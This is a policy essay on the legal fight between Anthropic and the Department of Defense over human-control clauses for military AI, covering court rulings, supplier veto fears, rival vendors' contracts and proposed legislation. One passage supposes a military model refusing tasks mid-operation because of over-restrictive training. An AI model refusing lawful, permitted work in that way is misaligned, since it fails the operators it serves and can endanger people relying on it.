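The government argues that voters elect the president to command the armed forces and did not elect Anthropic's executives, so the Secretary should decide when the two sides disagree about how much risk a weapon may pose. Katsas wrote that "in our Republic" the president and the Secretary must balance the competing risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Amodei has also said that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

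This is a good reason to let the government refuse a clause, but it does not show that signing one would give up command, because the official who signs is using the elected government's authority. Governments accept limits on what they buy, though these limits can cause problems. In 2022 Switzerland refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made anti-aircraft ammunition on to Ukraine. Germany still commanded its own forces, but it could not send shells it had paid for, and it later ordered new ones from a factory in Germany.

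The government also argues that soldiers must be able to rely on their equipment. Katsas described a "deeply sobering prospect" of over-restricted models shutting down and making operations fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A model that refuses a task during a battle could get people killed, but the refusal would come from the model's training, not from a human-control clause. The Department could accept such a clause and still insist on a model trained for military work. It could also test that model before using it, as it already does.

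Two of the judges seemed to think unpredictability was reason enough. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, Bloomberg Government reported. That description, if accurate, applies equally to every competing model. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model, so its case against Anthropic depended on trust. A vague clause does give the military some reason for distrust, because officers can't be sure what the supplier will object to next, which is a reason to write the clause precisely.

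The fear of a veto is the most serious part of the government's case. In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to activate its Starlink satellite internet around Sevastopol for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. Elon Musk refused because he did not want his company to take part in a major act of war. An army cannot plan around a supplier that makes such decisions during an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, makes the same point about Anthropic. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses".

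A clause that lists its exceptions avoids this danger, because both sides know before a battle what it allows. The illustrative clause, for example, permits missile defence without a call to the licensor. The danger returns if the supplier alone can interpret the clause and immediately cut off the service. A supplier that hosts the model could do that, but Anthropic could not switch off a model on the Department's network. The Department should therefore care more about who may suspend the service, and how quickly, than about whether a clause exists.

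### The case for the company

Anthropic's main argument is that it knows how its model fails. Amodei told the Department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and referred to the model's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Such a warning from a manufacturer deserves attention, especially when it costs the manufacturer sales. If an engine maker says its engine stalls in heavy dust, an air force should not overrule it merely because elected officials appoint the generals.

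But the air force can test the engine, and the Department already tests each Claude model. It also knows how its units use the answers, so over time it may learn more than Anthropic about how Claude performs in a strike cell. An argument based on reliability should no longer apply once the model is reliable. The company would therefore have a stronger case if it told the Department how often Claude makes errors, such as mistaking a crane truck for a rocket launcher, and what error rate would lead it to reconsider its terms.

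Anthropic also has a moral reason for the limits, which would still apply if models improved. It told the court that giving them up would contradict its "deeply held values". Officials don't have to share those values or buy Claude, and a company doesn't have to prove its values are right before declining a sale. The two sides agreed on this far more than their public statements suggest. Hegseth said the Department had many other vendors, and Amodei offered to help it switch.

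The Defense Production Act is the main legal threat to a company's freedom to decline. It lets the government require a company to accept its orders and put them ahead of other customers'. It is much less clear whether the government can also use the Act to make a company sell a product on terms it offers to nobody, and Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use it. A forced sale would also be awkward, because the Department would depend on unwilling engineers for the next model while claiming that it couldn't trust the supplier.

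A company may decline the government's terms, but that does not entitle it to a place in another contractor's product. If the Department dropped its direct contract but Palantir kept Claude in a targeting system, the restrictions would still apply to the Department through Palantir. The government used this argument to defend a designation that covers subcontractors. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules already provide ways to deal with risky subcontractors, and that the record contained no explanation of why they would not work. The Department could also require in Palantir's contract that the system not contain Claude, which would protect its freedom to choose without calling an American company an adversary.

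The fairest result is probably that the government can refuse the clause and the company can refuse to sell without it. Neither elected command nor battlefield reliability justifies stopping a contractor from using Claude for its payroll. The government conceded in California that it had no legal basis for Hegseth's order on this, though it would not agree to an injunction against the order.

### When rivals say yes

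A company's refusal may achieve little if another company supplies the same thing. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the Department's break with Anthropic, Google signed in April, and xAI also has a deal. The Department got its any-lawful-use terms and lost only one supplier.

The replacement could even make things worse. Suppose Claude gets 10% of its target nominations wrong and the next-best model gets 12% wrong. In a shift with 240 nominations, switching models would mean about 29 mistakes instead of 24. If officers catch three quarters of them, about one more wrong target gets through in every shift. These numbers are invented, but a company that believes its model is the most careful has to consider that it might save more lives by staying and improving the model than by leaving on principle.

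But staying helps only if the company keeps some influence. Under a licence that allows any lawful use on a sealed network, the company would have no contractual right to object to an unapproved strike and would probably never hear of one.

Anthropic's refusal may also have affected its rivals' contracts. OpenAI and Google both included wording on autonomous weapons, and OpenAI negotiated additional limits on surveillance within days. Their wording on weapons is weak, and nobody outside the negotiations knows whether the Department would have agreed to it anyway, but public attention plausibly made it harder to sign with no limits. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, which their employers can't ignore because they compete for a small number of researchers.

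The punishment, however, discourages companies from setting such terms. Anthropic estimated that if the government's measures took full effect, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts about being associated with the company. One partner with a contract worth millions a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons. These figures come from Anthropic's executives, but the government did not dispute them. A smaller supplier might not survive such losses.

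Suppliers would have more power if they refused together, but they would risk breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors about their terms of sale. One company's refusal therefore probably affects the wording of contracts more than what the army does. It still keeps the company out of attacks it considers wrong, which may be reason enough for its founders and staff. Protecting people from unapproved attacks requires a rule that applies to every supplier.

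### Writing the limit into law

Congress can pass a law requiring human control of weapons, because the Constitution gives it the power to regulate the armed forces. Its members are elected, so the objection that a company is exercising a veto would not apply. The law would also cover software the military writes for itself and models it downloads.

If Congress required a person to approve each target, existing contracts would not need to be renegotiated, because an any-lawful-use term permits only lawful uses. An attack without that approval would exceed what the supplier had agreed to. OpenAI's ban on independently directing autonomous weapons applies only where a rule requires human control. The statute would be such a rule, and the Department could not rewrite it. A supplier that discovered a violation could bring a contract claim, though secrecy and proof would still be obstacles.

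Current law does much less. The defence act for 2024 requires the Secretary to tell Congress about changes to Directive 3000.09, and the act for 2025 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2025 act also states that it is American policy that AI should not weaken the principle that humans carry out a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these provisions requires human approval of an ordinary strike.

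Several proposals reached Congress in 2026. The Senate's version of the defence bill for 2027 contains provisions on human control, Senator Mark Kelly proposed an amendment, and an October bill deals with oversight of commercial models. Congress had not finished the defence bill in early December, and provisions in one chamber's version often change or disappear in negotiations with the other. The defence bill is still a good way to pass such provisions, because Congress has passed one every year since 1961, whereas most separate bills never get a vote. Any proposal that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses and has to be reintroduced.

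The wording of a statute will matter as much as the wording of a contract. If Congress enacts only the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment", the Secretary will no longer be able to drop the phrase by memo, which is worth something now that the directive is due for review every year. But the radar-hunting drone would remain lawful, and so would an officer's two-minute approval of forty vehicles. A stricter statute could follow the illustrative clause and require a separate human decision on each target that software nominates. A rule limited to "autonomous weapons", as the directive defines them, would not cover the approval of the forty vehicles.

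Enforcement would be easier in some ways than under a licence. Congress can demand approval records, question officials in closed session and withhold money. It could also bar the Department from spending money on attacks that lack the required approval. An official who knowingly breaks a spending limit can face criminal penalties under the Anti-Deficiency Act, although prosecutions are almost unknown. Ordinary courts would be less useful, because few people could show a right to sue and much of the evidence would be secret.

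The administration could object that a detailed statute interferes with the president's command in wartime. Presidents have often made this argument when signing defence bills, and judges have seldom had to settle it. A president can also veto the bill, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. An administration that cut off a supplier over a human-control clause may not welcome a stricter one from Congress. But it would find a refusal harder to explain, because its main complaint was that an unelected company had set the limit.

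Congress could also address the problem that the two rulings exposed by amending both supply-chain laws so that openly refusing a contract term is not by itself a supply-chain risk. The Department would still be free to buy elsewhere. A company could then offer a human-control clause and risk losing only the sale.
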